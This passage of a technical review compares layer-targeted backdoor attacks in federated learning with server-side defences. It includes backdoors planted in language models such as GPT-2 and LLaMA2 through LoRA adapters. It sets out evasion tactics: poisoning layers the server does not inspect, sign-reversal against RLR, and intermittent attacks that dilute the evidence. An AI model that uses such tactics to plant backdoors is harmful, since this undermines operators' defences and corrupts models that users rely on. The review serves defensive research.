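|---|---|---|
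| VGG19, Multi-Krum, IID | 99.5% | 98% (Yu and colleagues) |
| VGG19, Multi-Krum, non-IID | 91% | 39% (Yu and colleagues) |
| ResNet18, Multi-Krum, non-IID | 93% | 68% (Yu and colleagues) |
| VGG19, FLAME, non-IID | 93% | 65.5% (Foroughi and colleagues) |
| ResNet18, FLAME, non-IID | 93% | 57% (Foroughi and colleagues) |
| Small network, FLAME, non-IID | 100% | 46.5% (Foroughi and colleagues) |

Several of the lower acceptance rates for malicious updates are close to the rates for honest ones. In Yu and colleagues' VGG19 test, Multi-Krum accepted 39% of malicious updates and 41% of honest ones. In Foroughi and colleagues' ResNet18 test, FLAME accepted 57% of malicious updates and 64% of honest ones. One would expect this if the small target worked but the disguise contributed little, as in the ablation without the two measures.

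Making the target even smaller raised the acceptance rate only modestly. When Yu and colleagues searched through pairs of layers in ResNet18, Multi-Krum accepted the resulting updates 92% of the time with IID data and 76% with non-IID data. In the same comparison, it accepted 86% and 68% of the updates from layer substitution, which can choose more layers.

Yan and colleagues' results are the main evidence against selecting layers. BadNets had a higher average backdoor success rate (BSR) in 12 of their 21 comparisons under existing defences or plain averaging. But on CIFAR-100, poisoning selected layers achieved a BSR of 91% under Multi-Krum, compared with 4% for BadNets, and 87% under FLAME, compared with 1%.

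Yan and colleagues' comparisons between the two attacks may be unreliable. With plain averaging on ResNet18 and CIFAR-10, the model's ordinary accuracy was 86% under BadNets but only 75% under layer substitution. With their own defence, it was 90% under BadNets and 79% under layer substitution. In Zhuang and colleagues' experiments with plain averaging, accuracy was about the same under both attacks. Poisoning fewer layers is unlikely to lower accuracy by 11 points, so Yan and colleagues may have trained the models differently for the two attacks.

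Sampling could also explain part of the difference. Yan and colleagues describe drawing ten clients at random each round. If they didn't fix the number of malicious clients, about a quarter of the rounds would have had two or more. Similar malicious updates can make each other look less unusual.

Their FLAME result is the hardest to reconcile with other work. In their tests, BadNets reached 93% on ResNet18, whereas Zhuang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues found less than 10%. In *FedSurrogate*'s tests on CIFAR-10, with 20 clients and four attackers, FLAME caught 99.8% of the updates from an ordinary backdoor attack but also flagged 32% of honest ones. Researchers should therefore check that their implementation of FLAME stops BadNets before they test a layer attack against it. If it doesn't, they can't tell from the test whether a smaller target helps an attacker get past FLAME.

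## What happens when the defender checks individual layers

A distance computed over the whole model can hide a change to a few layers. Measuring each layer separately makes such a change easier to detect, and several defences now do this. Researchers have tested few of these defences against an attacker who chooses which layers to poison, and in those tests the backdoor has usually survived.

### Running Multi-Krum on every layer

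Zhuang and colleagues built a layer-wise defence to test their own attack, layer substitution. They adapted Multi-Krum, which they considered the most effective existing defence against the attack. In their adaptation, the server compares all the clients' versions of one layer, drops those furthest from the rest, averages the others and moves on to the next layer. The server can therefore keep a client's first layer and drop its last.

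The table compares the attack's backdoor success rate (BSR) under this defence with its average under ordinary Multi-Krum in the main experiments. The last two columns give accuracy on ordinary inputs.

| Network and data | BSR, ordinary | BSR, layer-wise | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, layer-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, IID | 95.2% | 87.3% | 78.2% | 75.8% |
| VGG19, IID | 94.4% | 94.8% | 80.3% | 80.2% |
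| ResNet18, non-IID | 90.1% | 52.4% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| VGG19, non-IID | 75.9% | 64.3% | 69.3% | 69.8% |

The layer-wise check weakened the attack in three of the four cases, by 38 points on ResNet18 with non-IID data, but Zhuang and colleagues rightly conclude that it can't filter out the attack effectively.

Measurements of how far each critical layer of ResNet18 was from the honest versions help explain why the backdoor survived. The final weight matrix differed clearly from the honest versions, but the critical convolutional layers hardly differed. The server could therefore remove the poison from the final layer while the backdoor remained in the convolutional layers. This fits the earlier finding that the attack still works when 60% of the critical layers are left out.

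The layer-wise version may also have been too lenient. It keeps all but $f$ of the clients' versions of each layer, where $f$ is the number of attackers the server allows for. With $f = 2$, the value in the main experiments, it would keep eight of ten, whereas ordinary Multi-Krum kept four. A poisoned layer that looked exactly like an honest one would then pass 80% of the time instead of 40%. A stricter version might have stopped more of the attack, but it would have built each layer from fewer clients' data.

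### Comparing outputs instead of weights

FLARE examines how a model behaves rather than how its weights have moved. The server runs some clean sample inputs through every client's model (ten per class in Zhuang and colleagues' experiments) and records the outputs of the penultimate layer, the last one before the final classification. Models whose outputs differ from the others' get less weight in the average. These are the average BSRs:

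| Network | Data | BadNets (every layer poisoned) | Layer substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | IID | 2.3% | 68.8% |
| VGG19 | Non-IID | 94.5% | 70.2% |
| ResNet18 | IID | 3.8% | 88.2% |
| ResNet18 | Non-IID | 6.2% | 53.7% |
| Small network | IID | 0.1% | 88.0% |
| Small network | Non-IID | 1.5% | 78.2% |

FLARE stopped BadNets in five of the six cases but never stopped layer substitution. It also stopped the version of the whole-model attack that adds a penalty for moving far from the global model. On ResNet18 with IID data, that attack had a BSR of 93% under plain averaging with the mildest penalty, but only 3% under FLARE. Limiting the total distance was therefore not enough to evade FLARE, but choosing layers was. Yu and colleagues also found in their reruns that FLARE doesn't stop layer attacks.

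FLARE probably has two blind spots. The network computes the penultimate outputs before it reaches the final layer, so poison in the final layer can't affect them. Zhuang and colleagues found that ResNet18's final weight matrix was critical for every patterned trigger they tried. The sample inputs also contain no trigger, so a backdoor that doesn't affect predictions on clean inputs may hardly change the penultimate outputs, even if it sits in an earlier layer. Poisoning only the final layer, and then only earlier layers, would show how much each blind spot matters.

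### Voting on the direction of each parameter

RLR checks every parameter rather than whole layers. For each one, the server adds 1 for every client whose update raises it and subtracts 1 for every client whose update lowers it. If the total is 4 or more, or −4 or less, the server applies the average change as usual. Otherwise, it applies the change in the opposite direction, on the theory that the clients disagree because some of them are malicious. With ten clients, the server needs at least a seven-to-three split to apply the change as usual.

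Honest clients often disagree too. If each client's sign were a coin toss, the chance of a split no wider than six to four would be

$$\frac{\binom{10}{4} + \binom{10}{5} + \binom{10}{6}}{2^{10}} = \frac{672}{1024} \approx 66\%$$

so the server would reverse about two-thirds of such parameters. Even if each client had an 80% chance of moving a parameter in the common direction, the server would reverse 12% of them. Zhuang and colleagues saw this in practice when they ran RLR on the small Fashion-MNIST network with IID data and no attacker at all. The server still reversed a significant number of parameters.

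On that network, RLR held layer substitution to a BSR of 0% with both IID and non-IID data, the clearest success of any defence in these tests. The attackers then reversed their changes to the critical layers before sending them. If poisoned training raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.56, for example, the client sends 0.44, and the server's reversal pushes the weight up. Reversing the changes raised the average BSR to 41% with IID data and 66% with non-IID data.

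The adaptation backfired on the larger networks. RLR failed to reverse the poisoned changes in VGG19 and ResNet18, so the original attack still worked, with average success rates of 72% to 89%, while the reversed version never reached 1%. An attacker therefore has to know both that the server uses RLR and how RLR will treat the particular network. The adaptation works only because the server responds predictably and in a way that helps the attacker. If the server left disputed parameters unchanged, sending reversed changes would achieve nothing, but honest training could no longer update any parameter on which clients disagreed.

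Knowing how an attack works isn't always enough to stop it. Guo and colleagues gave a defender full knowledge of their pill attack, and a defence that combined distance with cosine similarity still couldn't stop it. The attack's rescaling steps adjust both of those quantities, so a defence aimed at the narrow path itself might have worked better.

### Layer-aware defences that have faced only whole-model attacks

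FLARE and RLR are older than layer substitution, so only later researchers could test them against it. Some newer defences were built to examine individual layers, but their designers tested them against attacks that spread the damage over the whole model.

*Robust Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning via Layer-based Aggregation* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presented FedRoLA, in which the server gives each client a score based on cosine similarity at every layer it consults. It treats high scores as suspicious because malicious updates tended to score higher than honest ones. At each layer, the server starts with a threshold of 0.9 and lowers it in steps of 0.1 until it has flagged at least one client, but it never flags half the clients or more. It then looks for clients flagged at every consulted layer. If there are none, it looks for clients flagged at all but one layer, and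 so on until it finds at least one client.

Counting flags this way works well against an attack on the whole model, which can be flagged at every layer. An attacker who poisons two layers may get only two flags. Suppose the server checks 20 layers and each honest layer has a 5% chance of being flagged by accident. About 7.5% of honest clients would then have three or more flags. With nine honest clients in a round, at least one would have more flags than an attacker with two in 51% of rounds, and the server would suspect the wrong client.

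FedRoLA limits the harm from such mistakes by reducing a suspected client's influence instead of removing its update. It counts how often it has classified each client as malicious or benign, and gives clients with bad records lower probabilities. It also adjusts the probability of checking a layer when that layer flags more than half the clients or none of them. If this leads the server to check layers that separate clients well, it should help against an attacker who keeps poisoning the same layers. But an attacker might wait until the server rarely checks a layer and then poison it.

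The tests used 128 clients, a quarter of them malicious, and five untargeted attacks, including Min-Max and the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. FedRoLA caught 92.8% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged 6.4% of honest ones, whereas existing defences on average caught 67.3% and wrongly flagged 33.4%. None of the five attacks targets selected layers. This omission is surprising because the paper cites layer substitution, an attack that three of its four authors also worked on.

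The tests give only weak evidence that checking layers individually helps. When Yan and colleagues treated the entire model as one layer, model accuracy with the more accurate of FedRoLA's two scoring methods fell by a median of only 0.3 points across 25 comparisons, and it rose slightly in seven of them. With the other method, which needs less computation, checking individual layers improved accuracy every time, by a median of about one point. Checking layers individually should help only a little when the attack leaves evidence throughout the model.

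SimAttack, which the FedRoLA team designed to evade its own defence, was the closest to a selective attack in these tests. It changes only a share of the parameters, keeps the update's direction close to that of honest updates, and raises or lowers the share depending on how the global model moved in the last round. FedRoLA caught between 52% and 78% of malicious updates, down from between 91% and 97%. The damage was limited, as the global model's accuracy was less than two points lower than under the worst existing attack. But SimAttack chooses parameters without regard to layer, so we can't tell from this result what would happen if it concentrated its changes in one or two layers.

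### Rescaling layers and inspecting heat maps

FedDet rejects no one. Yang, Gu and He, in *A Robust and Efficient Federated Learning Algorithm against Adaptive Model Poisoning Attacks*, have the server measure the length of each client's version of a layer, find the median length, and rescale every version to match it. If $w_{j,i}$ is layer $i$ from client $j$, the server multiplies it by

$$\frac{\operatorname{median}(\|w_{1,i}\|, \ldots, \|w_{n,i}\|)}{\|w_{j,i}\|}$$

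and then averages. A poisoned layer of length 14 among honest ones of about 4 shrinks to about 4, even if the client's whole update looked normal.

FedDet's rescaling shortens overlong layers but keeps their direction, so a layer of normal length that points the wrong way passes unchanged. It can even help attackers who limit each layer to the length of the last global update, because their layers are usually shorter than honest ones. If honest layers have length 5 and the attacker's has length 3.3, FedDet makes the attacker's layer about 50% longer.

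The paper proposes FedDet partly because attackers may poison only some parameters, such as those that honest clients seldom update, but its tests don't include that case. They use untargeted attacks such as Min-Max. One attack tailors its changes to FedDet layer by layer, but it still poisons every layer. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, the model reached 41% accuracy under FedDet and 30% under Krum when 20% of clients were malicious and the attack was tailored to the defence. Multi-Krum did better than FedDet there. On CIFAR-10, raising the malicious share from 12.5% to 30% cut FedDet's accuracy from 37% to 15%.

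LayerCAM-AE, like FLARE, looks at what a client's model does with an input. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Defending Federated Learning against Poisoning Attacks*, have the server show the same test image to every client's model and draw a heat map of the regions that influence its prediction. The map comes from the last convolutional layer, but it also reflects the layers before it. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its inputs, then tries to reproduce all the maps. It does this badly for unusual ones. The server flags a client when the reconstruction error exceeds

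$$\bar{R} + \beta s$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average error, $s$ is the standard deviation and $\beta$ is a setting.

In tests with 21 honest clients and three attackers, LayerCAM-AE correctly classified every client as honest or malicious on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and CelebA. On SVHN and CIFAR-100, it did so with both IID and non-IID data. In one example, the honest clients' errors were about 0.007 and all three attackers' errors were 0.214. Multi-Krum caught no more than 10% of the attackers in the same experiments.

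The threshold works less well as the number of attackers grows, because their errors also raise the average and the standard deviation. If $m$ of $n$ clients share one large error and the rest share one small error, the large error lies exactly $\sqrt{(n-m)/m}$ standard deviations above the average, however extreme it is. For three attackers out of 24, that distance is 2.65. This fits the reported results, in which detection was perfect for $\beta$ between 1 and 2, but the server missed a sixth of the attackers at 2.5. With five attackers out of 24, the distance drops to 1.95, and a server using $\beta = 2$ would miss all of them. But when $\beta$ was lowered to 0.5, the server flagged 32% of honest clients.

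The attacks in these experiments aimed to ruin the model, and the damage shows in its response to an ordinary image. A model with a backdoor in a few layers might still produce a normal heat map, because the test image contains no trigger.

FLGuardian targets this kind of attack more directly. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a defence that clusters measurements from each layer to detect layer-specific poisoning. The paper compares FLGuardian with its own defence, but only against Min-Max, the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, and an attack designed for news recommendation, none of which selects layers to evade detection.

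EnCAgg compares whole updates rather than individual layers. It reduces each update to two numbers, measured along the directions in which clients differ most, and clusters the results. Poison in a small part of the model would stand out only if it caused some of the largest differences between clients. With non-IID data, the differences between honest clients could easily be larger.

Raj P V and colleagues complain that researchers test defences with such different datasets, attacks and measures that their results are hard to compare. For layer-aware defences, many of the relevant tests are missing altogether. A useful minimum would be to test each defence against layer substitution and against the same attack with randomly chosen layers.

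### How often an inspection reaches a poisoned layer

A server may not check every layer, whether to save computing time or because some layers give too many false alarms. Suppose a model has 20 layers, the attacker poisons two, and the server inspects five at random. The chance that it misses both poisoned layers is

$$\frac{15}{20} \times \frac{14}{19} \approx 55\%$$

so it inspects at least one of them 45% of the time. If it draws a new sample each round, the chance of inspecting a poisoned layer at least once in five rounds is $1 - 0.55^5$, or about 95%.

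A server that always inspects the same five layers gets very different results depending on what the attacker does.

| Layers inspected | Layers poisoned | Chance of a hit in one round | Chance in five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random each round | Fixed | 45% | 95% |
| Random each round | Random each round | 45% | 95% |
| Same five | Fixed, outside the five | 0% | 0% |
| Same five | Fixed, at least one inside the five | 100% | 100% |
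| Same five | Random each round | 45% | 95% |

Changing which layers to poison helps the attacker only if the server would otherwise inspect the poisoned layers. If the server checks a fixed list that the attacker knows, the attacker should always poison layers outside it, which the server never inspects. Switching layers at random would instead expose the attack to inspection in nearly half the rounds. If the server chooses layers at random, switching doesn't change the chance that it inspects a poisoned one.

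The attacker can't always avoid the layers the server checks, because a backdoor needs particular layers. If the server checks every layer that could carry the backdoor, the attacker has no unchecked layer to put it in. But those layers depend on the trigger and the network, so checks that cover one attack may miss another.

CosDefense checks only the final layer, comparing each client's weights there with those of the global model. Its results show that a defense can inspect a poisoned layer and still miss the poison. In the FedRoLA tests, where the attacks changed the whole model, including the final layer, CosDefense at its worst caught about half of the malicious updates and flagged at least 80% of the honest ones. On non-IID CIFAR-100, Zheng and colleagues found that the global model reached only about 1% accuracy under CosDefense, compared with about 70% under LayerCAM-AE.

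Now suppose the server recognises poison in 30% of the poisoned layers it inspects. Its chance of catching the attacker falls from 45% to about 15% in one round, and from 95% to 54% over five. It would need about 19 rounds to get back to 95%. Inspecting all 20 layers would raise the chance in a single round to 51%, because either of the two poisoned layers might reveal the attacker. Inspecting more layers therefore can't fully make up for a weak test. When poisoned convolutional layers look almost honest, as in Zhuang and colleagues' experiment, the server needs a better test rather than more inspections.

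All these figures count only the rounds in which a given client takes part. If a server picks ten of 100 clients each round, as in the usual layer substitution experiment, a client takes about 50 rounds of training to appear five times, and a backdoor may be working long before then.

### The price of checking many layers

Every extra layer the server tests is another chance to flag an honest client. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the results are independent, an honest client passes the tests on 20 layers with probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, so the server flags it 64% of the time. In a round with nine honest clients, the server would flag about six. For the 62 layers that Zhuang and colleagues count in ResNet18, the chance of flagging an honest client is 96%.

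The usual remedy for the extra false alarms is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 20 layers and an acceptable rate of 5%, each test gets a rate of 0.25%, and the chance of flagging an honest client falls to 4.9% if the layers are independent. The correction also works when they aren't, but it makes poisoned layers harder to detect.

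| Tests per client | Threshold, in standard deviations | Chance of flagging an honest client | Chance of recognising one poisoned layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, uncorrected | 1.64 | 64% | 91% |
| 20, corrected | 2.81 | 5% | 58% |
| 62, corrected | 3.15 | 5% | 44% |

A defender with good reason to suspect certain layers can therefore gain a lot by testing only those. Testing fewer layers keeps the thresholds low, but it leaves the attacker untested layers to poison. The server could also require alarms at several layers before it acts. If it required three, an honest client would have a 7.5% chance of being flagged at the uncorrected threshold, but an attacker who poisoned two layers would be flagged only if there was also a false alarm at another layer.

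Non-IID data makes the calculation less reliable, because an honest client with unusual data may have layers that differ from other clients' layers. If such a client's false-alarm rate is 20% at three of the 20 layers and 5% at the rest, the chance of at least one false alarm, without correction, rises from 64% to 79%. Raising the threshold at layers that naturally vary a lot would reduce these false alarms, but it would also give an attacker more room to poison those layers.

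Zheng and colleagues ran into this problem with Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Some honest clients had no examples of the class in the server's test image, so their heat maps looked different from the others'. The paper reports that LayerCAM-AE wrongly flagged 23.8% of honest clients, but also that its overall detection accuracy was 98.8%, which would imply a rate below 1%. At least one of these figures must be wrong. The global model lost 12% in test accuracy, so the defence had some difficulty with this dataset either way.

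### Combining evidence from several rounds

A server can also reduce false alarms by requiring more than one suspicious result before it excludes a client. LayerCAM-AE takes a vote over three rounds and by default requires two suspicious results. If an honest client has a 5% chance of a false alarm each round, the chance of two or more in three rounds is only 0.7%. But voting helps only with false alarms caused by chance variation between rounds. If an honest client's data are so unusual that the server flags it 60% of the time, the vote raises its chance of exclusion to 65%. Voting also protects attackers who are hard to recognise. If the server flags an attacker 30% of the time, the vote would exclude it only 22% of the time.

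Adding up scores uses more of the evidence than counting votes, and it shows why an attacker who keeps poisoning the same layer is easier to detect. Suppose each honest layer's score varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and poisoning a layer raises its score by 1 on average. In a single round, the poisoned layer would exceed the corrected threshold of 2.81 only about 4% of the time. Over 16 appearances, the poison adds an average of 16 to the layer's total, while random variation has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{16} = 4$. The total is then four standard deviations above normal on average, and the server would detect the poisoned layer 88% of the time.

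An attacker who picks two of the 20 layers at random each round poisons any given layer in about one round out of ten. After 16 appearances, that layer's total is up by only 1.6, or 0.4 standard deviations, which the server can't tell from noise. The server could recover some of the evidence by adding the scores of all 20 layers. The client's grand total would be 1.8 standard deviations above normal whether the target was fixed or moving, because the attacker poisons two layers per round in both cases. This is weaker evidence than a fixed target leaves at a single layer, but moving the target doesn't remove it.

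Switching layers can also weaken the backdoor, so an attacker might instead leave less evidence by behaving honestly in some rounds. In the EnCAgg experiments, each malicious client decides independently each round whether to attack, partly to earn the server's trust. If a client poisons a fixed layer in half of its appearances, the average rise in that layer's score is halved, and the server needs 64 appearances instead of 16 to reach the same four standard deviations. Zhuang and colleagues trained for 200 rounds, in which each client would appear about 20 times.

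Several malicious clients can spread the flags among themselves by taking turns, but this works less well if they all poison the same layer, because the server can keep a record for each layer as well as for each client. With ten clients per round and a 5% false-alarm rate, a layer that nobody poisons would collect about 50 flags in 100 rounds, give or take 7. If one client poisoned it in each round and the server flagged 30% of those attempts, the layer would collect about 75, a clear excess even if no client had appeared often enough to be identified. If the attackers instead chose among all 20 layers at random, each layer would collect only two or three extra flags.

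The server's operator can use a record like this to identify a suspicious layer, but not to decide which clients to exclude. The operator could then inspect that layer in every round, or combine clients' versions of it with a stricter rule such as the median. Comparing layers requires a baseline for each one, however, because skewed data could make some layers collect more flags than others even with no attacker present. If the attack began in the first round, there may be no attack-free rounds from which to set that baseline.

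## Whether the results hold for language models and real deployments

Most experiments on choosing layers used image classifiers with at most tens of millions of parameters, in simulations where the researchers decided how many clients were malicious. Language models are larger and built differently, and clients often train only a small part of them. A real attacker would probably control far fewer clients than in these simulations. Any of these differences could change which parts of a model are worth poisoning, or whether choosing them helps.

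### Comparing layers in language models

*SDBA* (Choe, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared layers in three language models. The malicious client trained on poisoned data but set the gradient to zero everywhere except in one kind of layer, so only those layers could learn the backdoor. It attacked for dozens of rounds while the researchers tracked how well the backdoor worked in the global model. Layer substitution analysis tests only the client's own copy of the model, so it can't show how long a backdoor will survive honest training.

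The first model was an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running memory. It had 10 million parameters and predicted the next word in Reddit comments. The most effective single layer to poison was the input-to-hidden layer, which feeds each new word into the memory, but the backdoor there soon faded. Poisoning only the hidden-to-hidden layer, which carries the memory forward, often failed. Choe and colleagues chose to poison both layers because this made the backdoor last moderately longer. Zhuang and colleagues, by contrast, found the critical layers of a next-word model only in its encoder.

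GPT-2 is a transformer, a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. Choe and colleagues found four vulnerable kinds of layer and chose "mlp.c_fc", the first layer of the feed-forward part. They connect the result to earlier research suggesting that such layers recognise patterns in the input, which a model must do to respond to a trigger.

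Targeting one type of layer can still mean poisoning a large part of the model. The version of GPT-2 tested has 12 blocks, each with its own mlp.c_fc, the first feed-forward layer and the chosen target. If the attacker poisons all 12, the target contains about 28 million of the model's 124 million parameters, or 23%. Size may also affect the comparison between targets. The worst of the four, the attention layer attn.c_proj, has only a quarter as many weights as mlp.c_fc. But the second feed-forward layer is as large as the first and still did worse, so size doesn't fully explain the difference.

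In T5, a transformer with separate parts for reading a question and writing an answer, the critical layers included the embeddings, the feed-forward layers in both parts and the attention layers in the writing part. The best attack poisoned only the writing part's feed-forward layers.

Choe and colleagues also applied Neurotoxin's idea within the chosen layers, leaving out the parameters with the largest gradients because they expected honest clients to overwrite them. In the LSTM, the backdoor lasted longest when the attacker left out 80% of the input-to-hidden layer but none of the hidden-to-hidden layer. Leaving out nothing worked best in GPT-2, and leaving out 10% worked best in T5. Choe and colleagues suggest that honest updates don't easily overwrite a backdoor in a model as large as GPT-2. In their pseudocode, the gradients come from the poisoned training, so the attacker gives up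 the parameters that the backdoor would change most, which may also help explain the result.

SDBA's attacker chooses the layers before the attack and never revises the choice, so the method assumes that a simulation predicts how the real system will behave. The attacker will know the architecture, but measuring how long a backdoor lasts requires simulating honest clients with realistic data. Layer substitution doesn't need these simulated clients. The simulation's results must also carry over between tasks. For sentiment analysis with an LSTM, SDBA worked well on IMDB film reviews, but neither it nor the older attacks had much effect on the tweets in Sentiment140.

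### How long the backdoor lasted

Choe and colleagues let honest clients train each model until it converged, then added one malicious client to the ten in every attacked round. After a 100-round attack on the LSTM with no defence, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 3% within 36 rounds. Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted 118 rounds and SDBA's lasted 166.

The next table gives the lifespans under six defences, first for Neurotoxin and then for SDBA. Each column uses a different minimum success rate. Weak DP limits the length of updates and adds a little noise.

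| Defence, LSTM | Above 50% | Above 30% | Above 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 49 / 61 | 77 / 113 | 103 / 166 |
| Norm clipping | 61 / 107 | 77 / 135 | 166 / 218 |
| Weak DP | 25 / 25 | 63 / 113 | 133 / 218 |
| FLAME | 55 / 62 | 61 / 77 | 78 / 162 |
| Norm clipping and Multi-Krum | 0 / 13 | 0 / 17 | 0 / 47 |
| Weak DP and Multi-Krum | 46 / 78 | 62 / 89 | 78 / 162 |

SDBA never did worse than Neurotoxin, but much of its advantage came after the backdoor had become weak. The median gain in lifespan was about 74 rounds when measured until the trigger's success rate fell below 3%, but only about 12 when measured until it fell below 50%. An attacker who needs the trigger to work at least half the time therefore gains much less than the longest lifespans suggest.

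Both backdoors lasted longer with norm clipping than with no defence, possibly because the server also clips honest updates, which slows the training that would otherwise erase the backdoors.

In GPT-2, Choe and colleagues attacked for only 30 rounds and measured how long the success rate stayed above 50%.

| Defence, GPT-2 | Ordinary backdoor | Neurotoxin | SDBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 355 | 391 | 565 |
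| Norm clipping | Not reported | 423 | 561 |
| Weak DP | Not reported | 188 | 380 |

The ordinary backdoor lasted 355 rounds even though the attacker did not try to choose layers or avoid parameters. Choosing layers added about 200 rounds. The change of model seems to have mattered more, though the triggers and the length of the attack also differed.

The exact lifespans are uncertain because they are measured from the start of the attack in the paper's formula but from the end in its text. The LSTM figures fit the definition in the text, since a backdoor that lasted only 36 rounds from the start would have vanished during the 100-round attack. For GPT-2, the lifespans under the two definitions differ by at most 30 rounds.

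The larger gap is that Choe and colleagues didn't test SDBA against Multi-Krum or FLAME on GPT-2, or against any defence on T5. They write that comparing updates with so many parameters would take too much computation. That is surprising, because ten clients form only 45 pairs, and computing 45 distances over 124 million numbers takes about as much arithmetic as running GPT-2 on 70 words. Memory or the implementation may have been the obstacle. Without these tests, SDBA's results don't show that choosing layers helps a backdoor in a transformer get past a defence that compares whole updates.

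In *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that Neurotoxin trained and tested its backdoor on the same poisoned data. The backdoor lifespans it originally reported may therefore partly measure how long the model remembers particular examples. They also found that results depend heavily on whether malicious clients share one dataset, a detail most papers ignore.

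### When clients train only a small part of the model

Clients seldom retrain every parameter of a large language model. A common alternative is *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes each chosen table of weights $W$ and trains two thin tables beside it:

$$W' = W + AB$$

A $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million numbers. With a *rank* of 32, $A$ has 32 columns and $B$ has 32 rows, so the pair contains only 262,144 numbers. Clients send these two small tables, together called an adapter, and the attacker can't change the frozen weights.

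*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used adapters of this rank on LLaMA2-7B, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters. This left 16,777,216 parameters to train, the number expected from two adapters of 262,144 parameters in each of the model's 32 blocks. LoRA therefore cuts the number of trainable parameters by a factor of about 400, but an attacker choosing among adapters would still have 64 options, about as many as the 62 layers in ResNet18.

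With LoRA, however, the attacker has fewer clean parameters to hide among. One adapter makes up 1.6% of a LoRA update, while one full weight matrix makes up 0.25% of LLaMA2-7B. The adapters are also equal in size, so a server that checks them separately doesn't have to compare a tiny layer with a huge one. Computing distances between whole updates also takes little computation.

But *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a server that checks $A$ and $B$ separately can miss a harmful change that appears only in their product. Chen and colleagues also warn that, because a language model's layers depend on each other, judging them separately could cause false alarms or damage the model's ordinary performance.

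Some evidence suggests that small adapters make backdoors harder to plant. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) tested adapter ranks from 4 to 512 and found that lower ranks made models more resistant to backdoors but less resistant to untargeted poisoning. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), where the attacker is the server rather than a client, backdoors were harder to plant at rank 512 than at rank 1,024 or with full fine-tuning.

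Backdoors can still work at a low rank, though. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, planted them at rank 4 by spreading poisoned examples among honest clients. When 10% of the training data was poisoned, the backdoor worked on more than 92% of triggered inputs in every case. Their trigger was a word or short string of letters, which may take less capacity to learn than the attacks that struggled at rank 512.

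A server can also limit the attacker's options by deciding where the adapters go. *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Horus, a defence in which clients share adapters for only the first layer and the final classifier. An attacker can therefore target only the first layer, the classifier or both. The server can inspect both sets of adapters every round, so the attacker can't avoid inspection by changing targets.

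Horus uses these layers because their updates varied less between clients than those of a middle layer. In its tests, the adapter table on the input side also gave a steadier sign of poisoning than the one on the output side. But the tests used image data, and the final layer of an image classifier is often a good place for a backdoor, as it was in ResNet18 for patterned triggers. Restricting training to two layers may therefore still let the attacker poison the layer it would have chosen anyway.

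If clients train only a small final part of the model, or "head", and freeze the rest, an attacker has almost no choice of which layer to poison. Suppose a frozen network turns each image into 512 numbers and the head uses them to assign the image to one of 100 classes. The head then has 51,200 weights. An attacker could still target the 512 weights for one class, but not an earlier layer. *SABRE-FL* (2025) studies an even narrower case, in which clients share only short learned prompts for a frozen image-and-language model.

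This doesn't necessarily make poisoning easy to detect. *FedRACE* (Yan, Yang and Du, 2025) argues that checks on update distance, such as Krum and FLTrust, become less effective when clients train only a head. Its server tests how each client's head classifies shared summaries of the classes and looks for heads that disagree with the rest. On three image datasets, this caught up to 99.3% of malicious clients, with a false alarm rate below 1.2%. Backdoors still reached success rates of up to 40% against FedRoLA, which checks layers separately, and FLAIR, another defence. When there are only one or two small layers to examine, checking them separately has little advantage over checking the whole update.

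### Two conflicting tests on large language models

In the experiments on 7-billion-parameter models, the attackers poisoned training data without choosing which adapters to target. The experiments therefore show whether checks on the whole update work for LoRA updates, but not whether targeting particular adapters would help an attacker evade those checks.

Chen and colleagues used ten clients, up to four of them malicious, and all ten took part in each of 20 rounds. Five backdoors meant to make LLaMA2-7B give negative answers worked on 44% to 92% of triggered inputs under plain averaging and 49% to 88% under FLAME. FreqFed, which examines the frequency components of updates, did no better, with the backdoors working on 53% to 94% of triggered inputs.

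Chen and colleagues' explanation is that honest updates differ widely, while malicious ones resemble each other because they share a goal. Their defence, FedGraph, links clients whose updates point in similar directions and looks for unusual positions in the resulting network. It reduced the success rate of all five of those backdoors to 0%. This approach may be less suited to the usual experiment on choosing layers, because when a round has only one malicious client, there is no other malicious update for its update to resemble.

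Zhao and colleagues found the opposite about FreqFed. Both it and Krum kept backdoor success close to zero as long as fewer than half the clients held poisoned data. The difference could come from the data, which was IID in Zhao and colleagues' main experiments and non-IID in Chen and colleagues'. The attacks also differed. In Zhao and colleagues' study, honest clients trained normally on contaminated data, while Chen and colleagues' malicious clients enlarged their updates by 20%.

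Even without a defence, the attack's success depended heavily on how many clients were affected. Zhao and colleagues held the poisoned share of the data at 10% and measured a success rate below 1% when one client in ten was affected and above 60% when four in ten were. An attacker who contaminates data at only a few clients may therefore achieve nothing, even if the model was vulnerable in other experiments.

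### How many clients an attacker could control

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that research on poisoning assumes far too many malicious clients. In model poisoning, the attacker alters updates directly, which requires breaking into devices and keeping control of them. For systems with thousands to billions of devices, Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit at 0.01% of clients for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning.

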